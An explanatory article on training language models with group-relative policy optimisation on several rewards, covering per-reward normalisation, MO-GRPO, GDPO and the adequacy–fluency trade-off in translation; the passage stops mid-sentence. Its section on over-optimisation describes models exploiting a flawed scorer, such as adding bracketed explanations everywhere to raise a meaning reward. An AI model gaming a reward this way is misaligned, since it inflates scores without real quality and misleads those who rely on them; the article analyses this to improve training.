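# Balancing several rewards in group-relative policy optimisation

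## Training a language model on several rewards at once

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the algorithm makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its use spread quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with it in 2025.

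In mathematics a single reward can be enough, because the final answer is right or wrong. Most other tasks have several goals. A translation, for example, should keep the meaning of the source and read well. Developers usually add the rewards together and run GRPO on the total. The reward that varies most between answers then tends to have the most influence on training, and the model can neglect the rest. The main proposed remedy is to put the rewards on a common scale before adding them. That may even out their influence, but it won't necessarily keep the model from exploiting a flaw in one of them.

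### One step of GRPO

For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ answers. A scorer gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. The scorer may be a rule that checks the final result, or a reward model, meaning a second network that has learned to predict human preferences. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, the number that says how strongly to reinforce or discourage the answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

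Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. The group mean replaces the value model used in the older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Developers had to train that value model, a network about the same size as the language model, alongside the language model itself.

Two mechanisms then limit the update. Clipping uses the ratio of a token's probability under the model in training to its probability under the model that generated the answer, and removes any further gain from moving that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and used a KL coefficient of 0.04. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set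 of school mathematics problems.

*DeepSeekMath* describes a KL penalty as the standard guard against over-optimising a reward model. Many later projects leave it out, including *AgentMath* (2025), *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on, so it is risky to let the policy drift away from that text, whereas a rule that checks an answer works equally well everywhere. That argument is fair for mathematics but doesn't apply to translation, where the rewards mostly come from learned scorers.

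### Dr. GRPO and the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation has drawn much criticism. Suppose a group of eight answers is scored with a right-or-wrong reward. If four are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. If seven are right, the standard deviation falls to 0.33, each right answer gets +0.38, and the wrong one gets −2.65. Subtracting the mean alone would give ±0.5 in the first case, and +0.125 and −0.875 in the second. The division therefore doubles the advantages in the first case and about triples them in the second.

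Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves gain weight at the expense of those with more mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, goes further and claims that lopsided groups end up with larger advantages than even ones. The lone wrong answer does get a larger advantage, but the average size of an advantage is smaller in the lopsided group (0.66) than in the even one (1).

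Liu and colleagues' alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO also divides by answer length, which gives each token of a long wrong answer a smaller penalty and so does less to discourage rambling. Dr. GRPO drops this division. In their runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers were substantially shorter than under GRPO. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists the missing KL penalty as another of Dr. GRPO's changes, though Liu and colleagues assume no KL penalty throughout their paper.

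It is unclear how much all this matters for accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a small test on a 1-billion-parameter model, in which Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of 80 steps, against 52.6% for one standard run. The gap between the methods is about the size of the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. But the division rescales only the single number GRPO receives. If that number is a sum of several rewards, the division doesn't change the size of one reward relative to another.

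And it usually is a sum. With $K$ rewards, the developer picks weights $w_k$ and computes

$$R_i = w_1 r_{i,1} + w_2 r_{i,2} + \dots + w_K r_{i,K}$$

for each answer, then normalises $R_i$ within the group exactly as above. This is summed GRPO. The weights are often all 1, or come from trial and error. Some developers avoid the problem by having fewer rewards. The team behind *Reasoning Curriculum* trained on correctness alone and left out any reward for the format of the answer, on the ground that format rewards can hinder exploration.

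### Dominance and over-optimisation

Training a model on a sum of rewards can go wrong in two ways, which discussions of GRPO often confuse. One is dominance, where a single reward largely determines the advantage. The other is over-optimisation, where a reward keeps rising during training while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

Suppose a model writes four translations of one sentence. A scorer for meaning gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and a scorer for readability ranks them in the opposite order, with scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56. The totals are 1.40, 1.12, 0.94 and 0.66, which give advantages of +1.37, +0.33, −0.33 and −1.37. The meaning scores alone would give +1.37, +0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. The meaning reward is dominant because adding the readability reward barely changes the advantages. Dominance can occur without over-optimisation. If bilingual readers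 agree with the meaning scorer, training on these advantages produces translations that do keep more of the meaning.

In the next case, both scores vary equally, so neither dominates, but the scorer for meaning wrongly gives extra credit for bracketed explanations after difficult words. The model learns to add them everywhere. The score rises, but readers find the translations no more faithful and more annoying. This is over-optimisation without dominance, and it can also happen with a single reward.

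The two failures also require different evidence to detect. Dominance shows up in the training data, for instance as an advantage that tracks one reward closely and the others hardly at all. Detecting over-optimisation requires a held-out measure of quality, one not used in training, because the flawed reward looks healthy in the training data.

The term "reward hacking" is used for two different problems. It usually means over-optimisation, but *MO-GRPO* (2025), which proposes normalising each reward separately, uses it for dominance, where a model optimises one objective at the cost of the others. Giving all rewards equal influence addresses dominance by construction. Whether it also reduces over-optimisation has to be tested empirically. It could conceivably make over-optimisation worse if the flawed reward previously varied too little to matter, because equalising would increase its influence.

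### Adequacy and fluency

Translation is useful for studying these failures because its two main goals, adequacy and fluency, are well defined and partly opposed. Adequacy, also called accuracy, is how fully a translation keeps the meaning of the source. Fluency is how naturally it reads in the target language, judged without the source. Evaluators have used these criteria in some form since the 1960s.

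*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from translation. In the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", the word "Lehrerin" shows that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses that fact, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

Their general argument comes from information theory. They define the accuracy of a translation system as the negative of its average distance $\Delta$ from a reference, where the reference can be a human translation, the source text or both. Naturalness belongs to the system's output as a whole rather than to single sentences. It is the negative of the distance $D$ between the distribution of everything the system writes, $Q_y$, and the distribution $R_y$ of ordinary text in the target language. A system that ignored its input and printed random German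 newspaper sentences would be perfectly natural and useless. The best accuracy available at a naturalness of at least $N$ is then

$$A(N) = \max_{Q}\,\{-\Delta(Q)\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad -D(Q_y, R_y) \ge N$$

Flamich and colleagues prove that $A(N)$ never rises with $N$. This follows almost immediately, since tightening a constraint cannot raise a maximum. They also prove that the curve is concave if $D$ is convex in its first argument, so each further gain in naturalness reduces accuracy by at least as much as the previous gain of the same size.

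The claim that the curve falls is harder to establish. A perfectly accurate system is perfectly natural only if its output distribution happens to equal $R_y$. Flamich and colleagues hold that what counts as natural German should not depend on which language someone is translating from, which makes such a match very unlikely. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on this premise. The argument does not apply if human translations are the standard of naturalness, but an appendix derives a similar result for that case.

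Flamich and colleagues also looked for the trade-off in data. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each sentence in the test set of the 2024 WMT machine translation competition. They picked the best candidate for each sentence under many weightings of accuracy against naturalness. The selections formed a falling, concave curve, and every system in the competition lay below it.

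Human ratings of the competing systems showed a related pattern: among weak systems, better adequacy went with better fluency, but among the strongest it went with worse fluency, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. The entry from the company Unbabel led on the automatic metrics, but human raters preferred other systems. Flamich and colleagues judge that Unbabel had optimised it for Comet, a widely used scorer; its adequacy was high, but its fluency suffered. Comet had been over-optimised as a measure of overall quality but still worked as a measure of adequacy, since the human raters also found the entry's adequacy high.

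GRPO compares translations of one sentence at a time, so the relation between accuracy and fluency within a single sentence matters most for it. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) examined this relation in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*. For most source sentences, accuracy and fluency correlated negatively among the different translations. Pooled over a whole corpus, they could correlate positively: 0.39 for human ratings of WMT systems, and between 0.63 and 0.69 across three corpora when a translation model's probabilities were used instead of ratings. A relation that disappears or reverses when the data are pooled is known as Simpson's paradox. A likely cause here is that easy sentences get translations that are good in both respects and hard sentences get translations that are poor in both. In human ratings of translations from a Russian learner corpus,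 the correlation was negative within sentences but practically zero at the corpus level.

One example is the translation of "I issued you a refund of the book" into German. Three translations received accuracy scores of 23.0, 24.3 and 25.0 out of 25, and fluency scores of 25.0, 24.7 and 23.0. The most natural one uses the German for "gave" where the source has "issued".

Lim and colleagues have a short derivation of why this should happen. Write $x$ for the source and $y$ for a translation, and let $p(x|y)$ stand for accuracy and $p(y)$ for fluency. By Bayes' rule

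$$\log p(x|y) + \log p(y) = \log p(y|x) + \log p(x)$$

For a given source sentence, $p(x)$ is fixed, and good translations all have a similar, high $p(y|x)$. The right-hand side is then roughly constant, so a translation that gains on one term on the left must lose on the other. This argument applies only to good translations, and in the simulations the trade-off was stronger among the top tenth of candidates than among all of them. Rewards for adequacy and fluency should therefore agree fairly well early in training, when some answers in a group are simply bad, and conflict more as the model improves. However, the probabilities are an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, since the sentences with the sharpest trade-off in probability were not those with the sharpest trade-off in human judgement.

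### What translation scorers reward

GRPO needs an automatic score for every sampled answer, and translation research offers three kinds. A reference-based metric compares the output with a human translation, either by counting shared strings (BLEU, chrF) or by using a trained network (Comet, MetricX). Quality estimation (QE) judges the output against the source alone. A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge, with written instructions to rate an answer or choose the better of two.

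Most established metrics favour adequacy over fluency. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, using WMT data in which professional annotators had marked every error by type and severity. They separated adequacy errors from fluency errors and looked at pairs of systems where one was more adequate and the other more fluent. Such pairs made up 26% to 33% of the total, depending on the test set. An unbiased metric would prefer the more adequate system in half of them.

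| Scorer | What it reads besides the translation | Sides with adequacy, WMT systems | Sides with adequacy, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | human translation | 71% | 59% |
| chrF | human translation | 71% | 65% |
| Comet 22 | source and human translation | 67% | 73% |
| MetricX-24 | source and human translation | 64% | 70% |
| CometKiwi 22 XXL (QE) | source | 78% | 73% |
| MetricX-24 QE | source | 66% | 70% |
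| Gemma 3 4B, text probability | nothing | 38% | 47% |
| Human error total | source | 86% | 74% |

The human total leans further towards adequacy than any of the metrics. Researchers rank metrics by how well they reproduce that total, so the test favours metrics that give more weight to adequacy. Shayegh and colleagues trace part of this bias to how the total is calculated. It is the sum of adequacy and fluency penalties, and whichever varies more between systems determines the ranking, just as one reward can dominate a sum of training rewards. On average, the variance was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency.

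A more even test used artificial systems, for example one that always uses the most adequate translation available for each sentence and one that always uses the most fluent. On this balanced set, CometKiwi 22 XXL ranked below a version of MetricX that it had beaten on the real systems. The metrics' own bias towards adequacy or fluency mostly remained, as the last column of the table shows. Adding two popular metrics together therefore doesn't make a balanced reward, and may largely count adequacy twice.

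A follow-up by Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, withdraws part of the 2025 approach. The artificial systems turned out to be unrepresentative, with unrealistically little variation in quality from sentence to sentence. Nor is there a neutral balance to restore, because nobody knows the true distribution of translation systems. Shayegh and Kazemi instead keep the real systems and give them unequal weights, so that adequacy's share of the combined variance,

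$$\beta = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adequacy}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{adequacy}} + \sigma^2_{\text{fluency}}},$$

takes whatever value the evaluator chooses, within the limits of the data. With equal weights, the variances published in 2025 put $\beta$ at roughly 0.7 to 0.9 on all five test sets. The choice can decide which metric comes out on top. On the 2023 Chinese–English data the ranking of MetricX and xCOMET variants changed repeatedly as $\beta$ moved, while on the 2024 English–German data it stayed largely the same.

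## Why the reward that varies most takes over, and what normalising each reward changes

The reward that varies most has the most influence in summed GRPO, and variance has the same effect in the human error totals for translation. *MO-GRPO* measures a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. A correlation close to 1 means that GRPO nearly always reinforces answers that score well on that reward, while a correlation close to 0 means that a good score makes almost no difference to whether an answer is reinforced.

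### How closely the advantage follows each reward

Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of reward $k$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the total $R$ of all $K$ rewards. The summed-GRPO advantage is $A = (R - \text{mean}(R))/\sigma$. Subtracting a mean leaves a covariance unchanged, and dividing by $\sigma$ divides it by $\sigma$, so

$$\text{Cov}(r_k, A) = \frac{\text{Cov}(r_k, R)}{\sigma} = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{l \neq k} \text{Cov}(r_k, r_l)}{\sigma}$$

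The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by $\sigma_k$ gives the correlation:

$$\text{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{l \neq k} \text{Cov}(r_k, r_l)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma}$$

This is Theorem 1 of *MO-GRPO*. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero and only $\sigma_k/\sigma$ remains. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 25} \approx 5.10$, so their correlations with it are 0.20 and 0.98. The first reward accounts for about 4% of the variance in the advantage. *MO-GRPO* illustrates this case with simulated rewards, where the first has a negligible effect.

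Weighting a reward rescales it, so a weight of 5 on the first reward would balance the rewards' influence. But the developer would have to know the standard deviations in advance, and they change as the model learns.

The imbalance is worse when the rewards conflict. If two rewards have correlation $\rho$, the first reward's correlation with the advantage is $(\sigma_1 + \rho\sigma_2)/\sigma$, which is negative when $\rho$ is below $-\sigma_1/\sigma_2$. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, it reaches zero at $\rho = -0.2$. At $\rho = -0.5$, the first reward's correlation with the advantage is −0.33 and the second's is 0.98, so GRPO tends to reinforce answers that score badly on the first reward.

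Dr. GRPO has the same problem, because leaving out the division by $\sigma$ doesn't affect correlations.

MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{i,k} - \text{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}{\text{std}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}$$

Each term now has a variance of 1. Writing $\rho_{kl}$ for the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$, the variance of the sum is $K + \sum_k \sum_{l \neq k} \rho_{kl}$, and the covariance of reward $k$ with the sum is $\sigma_k(1 + \sum_{l \neq k}\rho_{kl})$. The correlation is therefore

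$$\text{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} \rho_{kl}}{\sqrt{K + \sum_{j}\sum_{l \neq j} \rho_{jl}}}$$

This is Theorem 2. The standard deviations have cancelled. For uncorrelated rewards the result is $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.71 for each of two rewards, whatever their scales. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$ it is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

When each reward is normalised before summing, both rewards have the same correlation with the advantage, and it is never negative. At $\rho = -0.5$ this correlation is 0.5, whereas under summed GRPO it is −0.33 for the reward that varies less and 0.98 for the one that varies more.

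*MO-GRPO* claims that all rewards contribute evenly, but with three or more rewards, that depends on how they correlate. Suppose two adequacy scorers agree perfectly and a fluency scorer is unrelated to both. The paper's theorem then gives each adequacy scorer a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, and fluency 0.45. Normalising each reward separately does not correct this double counting, so some later methods also take the correlations into account.

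Both theorems assume an infinitely large group, but their equations hold for any group size if the standard deviations and correlations are calculated from that group. In small groups, these values vary more from one group to the next. Among eight answers, two unrelated rewards typically show a chance correlation of about 0.38, positive or negative, so their correlation with the advantage ranges from roughly 0.56 to 0.83 across groups, though it is the same for both rewards within any one group.

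Normalising gives more influence to a reward that varies less than the others, even if its scorer is flawed. If the reward with a standard deviation of 1 came from a flawed scorer, its correlation with the advantage would still rise from 0.20 to 0.71.

### A test with 50 arms

*MO-GRPO* first tests the method on a bandit problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of 50 options, called arms. Each arm has a hidden value drawn from a standard normal distribution, and choosing it returns three rewards. Each reward is the hidden value plus noise, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first, 1 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The second reward also has a tenth of the first reward subtracted from it.

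The agent sampled eight arms per group, and the experiment used five random seeds. MO-GRPO found a better policy sooner than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which improved the second and third rewards slowly or not at all.

On average, all three rewards rank the arms in the same order, so there is no real trade-off between them. They differ in how noisy they are. While the agent is still choosing at random, the summed advantage correlates with an arm's hidden value at only about 0.31, because noise in the first reward dominates the sum. Normalising each reward raises this to about 0.91, since the almost noise-free third reward now counts as much as the first. The experiment is a favourable case for normalisation because the reward with the least variance is also the most reliable. Where small differences in a reward are mostly noise, as can happen with learned reward models, the same normalisation amplifies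 that noise.

### Four translations of one sentence

The small group below shows how the two methods can reinforce different answers. The adequacy scores have a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.055. The fluency scores have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.18, more than three times as large. Advantages are rounded.

| Translation | Adequacy | Fluency | Total | Summed GRPO advantage | Adequacy, normalised | Fluency, normalised | Per-reward advantage |
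|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.3 | 1.04 | −1.36 | 1.10 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 1.32 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 1.16 | −0.50 | −0.37 | −0.28 | −0.64 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.22 | −1.46 | 1.39 | −0.07 |

Under summed GRPO, the fourth translation has the highest advantage, almost twice that of the second translation, although it is the least adequate. The first translation is the most adequate but has the lowest advantage. Normalising each reward separately gives the highest advantage to the second translation, which ranks second on both measures. The first and fourth, each best on one measure and worst on the other, have advantages slightly below zero.

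Adequacy and fluency correlate at −0.81 in this group. Under summed GRPO, adequacy correlates with the advantage at −0.65 and fluency at 0.97, so training on this group would push adequacy down. Under per-reward normalisation, both correlate with the advantage at 0.31. These correlations are low because the two rewards largely cancel out. The advantages are also smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.62 instead of 1.

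Now suppose the adequacy scorer reports the same judgements on a scale from 0 to 100. The totals become 74.3, 72.6, 66.5 and 60.8, and the summed-GRPO advantages become 1.08, 0.76, −0.38 and −1.45. The translation that had the largest advantage now has the smallest, only because the units changed. The per-reward advantages don't change.

This invariance is easy to prove. Replacing $r_k$ by $a r_k + b$, with $a > 0$, multiplies the mean by $a$ and then adds $b$, and it multiplies the standard deviation by $a$, so both constants cancel in the normalised score. The proof covers only changes of this form; squaring a reward or taking its logarithm can still change the advantages. In practice, the invariance is also slightly inexact because the sample code in *MO-GRPO* adds 0.0001 to each standard deviation to avoid division by zero. A reward measured in extremely small units would therefore lose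 some of its influence.

### The collapse argument

GDPO appeared four months after MO-GRPO and normalises each reward in the same way, but for a different reason. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that summing the rewards before normalising discards information, because different combinations of rewards "collapse" into the same advantage.

Their main example has two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1, so an answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. Ignoring order, the pair of totals can be (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,1), (1,2) or (2,2). When the totals are equal, both advantages are zero. In the other three cases, summed GRPO gives −0.71 to the worse answer and +0.71 to the better one. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$; dividing by $G$ gives −1 and +1. When the other answer meets neither goal, an answer that meets both therefore gets the same advantage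 as an answer that meets only one.

Normalising each reward separately gives different advantages for totals of (0,1) and (0,2). With (0,1), only one reward differs between the answers, and the advantages are still ±0.71. With (0,2), both rewards differ, and the advantages double to ±1.41.

Dr. GRPO also separates these two cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu, Dong and colleagues respond by counting the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce as the number of answers or rewards grows. Dr. GRPO produces only slightly more sets than summed GRPO, while GDPO produces many more.

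Having more distinct advantage values isn't necessarily an improvement. Suppose that, of four answers, only the first meets goal A, only the second and third meet goal B, and the fourth meets neither. The first three all have a total reward of 1, so summed GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.58. Per-reward normalisation gives 0.73 to the first and 0.42 to the second and third, because fewer answers in the group met goal A. If the two goals matter equally, the three answers are equally good and should get the same advantage, as they do under summed GRPO. Favouring the rarer success may help the model learn a difficult goal, but that is a separate argument from preserving information.

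One of the paper's examples is also wrong. Three answers score (1,1,0) on one reward and (0,0,1) on another, so every total is 1 and summed GRPO gives no signal. Liu, Dong and colleagues state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. But the second reward is 1 minus the first, so the normalised scores are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which add up to zero for every answer.

The same is true of any two equally weighted rewards that are exactly opposed within a group. With three or more rewards, answers with equal totals can still get different advantages when each reward is normalised separately. For example, if one reward goes only to the first of four answers, another only to the second and third, and a third only to the fourth, every total is again 1, but the separately normalised rewards sum to 0.15, −0.15, −0.15 and 0.15.

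### GDPO's weights and its second normalisation

GDPO differs from MO-GRPO in allowing weights and in normalising a second time. The first step is

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k} - \text{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}{\text{std}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}$$

The second uses the mean and standard deviation of these sums over all the answers to all the prompts in the training batch:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

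Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Liu, Dong and colleagues added this batch step so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. The sum of $K$ uncorrelated normalised rewards has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K}$, so going from one reward to four would double the typical advantage. MO-GRPO has no such correction, so each added reward can make the updates larger relative to the KL penalty.

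The subtraction in the batch step has no effect, since the sums in each group already average zero. The division scales every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of answers or the relative influence of the rewards. A group in which the rewards conflict, like the four translations above, still has smaller advantages than other groups. A second normalisation within each group would have scaled them up to match.

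The factor changes over time. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) derives it for a single reward. If only $M$ of the $B$ groups in a batch have varying rewards, the batch step multiplies the ordinary GRPO advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$. For instance, when 128 of 512 prompts still produce mixed results, the advantages on those prompts double.

The evidence on whether the batch step helps is mixed. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that some of their runs failed to converge without it. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, compared GDPO with per-reward normalisation alone on mathematics problems with a limit on answer length. Without the batch step, average accuracy was 38.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 45.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. With it, accuracy was 13.4% and 14.7%, below the untrained models' 25.8% and 33.3%, although nearly all the answers were within the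 length limit. On tool calling, where the model must call external software correctly, the batch step raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.3% to 60.1% and made little difference to a smaller one. It isn't clear why accuracy was so low in the mathematics runs with the batch step, and the GDPO paper's own mathematics experiments, on other models, show no comparable failure.

### Which trade-off the model is trained on

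Per-reward normalisation makes the units of a reward irrelevant. The price is that a developer's weights no longer fix how much of one reward is worth giving up for another. Writing the weighted advantage as

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\,\bigl(r_{i,k} - \text{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})\bigr)$$

shows that the effective weight of reward $k$ is $w_k/\sigma_k$. In the group of four translations, with both weights set to 1, it is 18.3 for adequacy and 5.5 for fluency. A gain of 0.01 in adequacy is worth a loss of up to 0.033 in fluency.

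For another sentence, the standard deviations might be 0.20 for adequacy and 0.05 for fluency. The effective weights are then 5 and 20, so a gain of 0.01 in fluency outweighs any loss in adequacy smaller than 0.04. Suppose the model learns to give up 0.03 of fluency for 0.01 of adequacy on the first sentence, and 0.03 of adequacy for 0.01 of fluency on the second. Both changes raise the advantage, but adequacy and fluency each fall by a total of 0.02 across the two sentences. With any fixed pair of positive weights, at least one of these changes would lower the weighted sum, so per-reward normalisation isn't maximising any single weighted sum of the two rewards.

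Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove the general result. Their application is the engine and battery of a heavy-duty hybrid vehicle, with six costs such as fuel use, battery ageing and exhaust emissions. If the set weights add up to 1, normalising separately replaces them with

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{w_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l/\sigma_l}$$

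These equal the set weights only if every reward with a non-zero weight has the same standard deviation. In the translation group, for example, equal weights of 0.5 become 0.77 for adequacy and 0.23 for fluency. No weight changes by a factor greater than the ratio of the largest standard deviation to the smallest, but that ratio depends on the current policy, so the developer can't know it when choosing the weights. Rownak and colleagues therefore sum the rewards first, which keeps the set weights in proportion.

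Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, reach the opposite recommendation from the same algebra. They measure each reward in standard deviations, so in their view summing the rewards before normalising distorts the weights. It turns $w_k$ into $w_k\sigma_k/\sigma$, and changing one constraint's weight also alters the influence of the others. They acknowledge that normalising each reward separately does not exactly preserve the original objective either. Apart from a factor common to all the rewards, the two methods compare as follows.

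| Method | Weight on one point of reward $k$ | Weight on one standard deviation of reward $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Summed GRPO | $w_k$ | $w_k\sigma_k$ |
| Per-reward normalisation | $w_k/\sigma_k$ | $w_k$ |

The better choice depends on whether the rewards' relative sizes are meaningful. Rownak and colleagues first divide each cost by a fixed reference value, so their costs are on a common scale and the weights express a real preference. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also keeps the relative sizes of its reward terms, by subtracting each term's mean and dividing all of them by the standard deviation of the sum. By contrast, if a translation project adds a learned adequacy score to a readability formula, there is no reason why 0.1 on one should equal 0.1 on the other, so giving each a weight of 1 does not reflect a considered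 trade-off.

A possible compromise is to estimate each reward's standard deviation once, on a reference dataset, and divide by it throughout training. This puts the rewards on comparable scales and keeps their effective weights the same for every prompt. *MO-GRPO* reports a translation run in which this method performed only slightly worse than normalising within each group, and also avoided improving one reward at the other's expense. The paper concludes that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising group by group, but warns that the right scale differs between kinds of text.

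For right-or-wrong rewards, it is possible to write down what per-reward normalisation maximises. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with one such reward and a very large group, GRPO increases $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the prompt. Dr. GRPO increases $p$ itself. Since per-reward normalisation adds up the separate advantages, its objective for several right-or-wrong rewards is the average over prompts of

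$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$$

The slope of each term is $w_k/\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$, which is largest when the success rate $p_k$ is near 0 or 1. A percentage point gained at a success rate of 98% counts about 3.6 times as much as one gained at 50%. A graded reward, such as a translation score, has no equivalent formula because its average doesn't determine its standard deviation.

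It is also possible to cancel the division by accident. Jiang and colleagues normalise each reward separately but then weight it by $w_k\sigma_k/\sum_l w_l\sigma_l$, on the reasoning that a reward with more variance carries a stronger signal. The two $\sigma_k$ cancel:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l} \cdot \frac{r_{i,k} - \text{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}{\sigma_k} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

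This is the summed-GRPO advantage multiplied by $\sigma/\sum_l w_l\sigma_l$, a factor that is at most 1 and shrinks when the rewards conflict. The four translations get advantages of −0.81, 0.38, −0.30 and 0.72, so the fourth again has the highest. The method takes smaller steps on groups with conflicting rewards, but within any group it makes the same trade-off as summed GRPO.

A reward that is the same for every answer in a group has no effect on that group, because its deviations from the mean are all zero and implementations set its contribution to zero. This limits how far per-reward normalisation can balance rewards over a whole batch. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) add up each reward's squared advantages and find that every group in which the reward varies contributes the same amount. A reward's share of the batch's total signal is therefore proportional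 to the fraction of groups in which it varies.

A right-or-wrong reward with success rate $p$ varies in a fraction $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$ of groups of $G$ answers. With eight answers per group, a correctness reward that the model earns half the time varies in 99% of groups, while a format reward that it earns 98% of the time varies in only 15%. Correctness therefore supplies more than six times as much signal as format, even though the two have equal weights and equal influence in every group where both vary.

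## Readable translation into Japanese and Chinese

*MO-GRPO* tests per-reward normalisation on language models mainly through translation from English into Japanese and Chinese, where the output had to be accurate and easy to read. The experiments used three models of about 3 billion parameters each: SB Intuitions' Japanese model Sarashina 2.2, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. All three were trained to translate into Japanese, and Qwen and Llama were also trained to translate into Chinese. The training sentences came from the WMT competitions of 2021 to 2023, and the test sentences came from the 2024 competition.

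The accuracy reward came from BLEURT, a trained network that compares a translation with a human one. The readability reward came from jReadability for Japanese and TRank for Chinese. Both rewards had a weight of 1. As a held-out measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. It was instructed to consider closeness to the human translation and ease of reading for children and non-native speakers. These are the same two qualities the rewards covered, but neither method trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts.

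### Readability is not fluency

A readable text is easy for its intended readers to understand, while a fluent one sounds natural to a native speaker. A well-written court judgment is fluent but hard to read, and short sentences in basic vocabulary can be easy to read but sound stilted. The goal of these experiments was "easy Japanese", so they don't test the trade-off between adequacy and fluency. *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks* (Ichihara and Jinnai, 2025), a companion study by two of the same researchers, recommends easy Japanese for children, non-native speakers and emergency information.

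jReadability was designed for language teaching. Lee and Hasebe, in *Readability measurement of Japanese texts based on levelled corpora*, sorted extracts from Japanese textbooks and parliamentary transcripts into six levels of difficulty, and fitted a regression formula to them. Teachers are the tool's main users, according to *jReadability and jWriter* (2026), and they choose or adapt texts for their students with it. The reward came from an unofficial Python version, listed on the software index PyPI as a calculator for learners of Japanese. Its formula is

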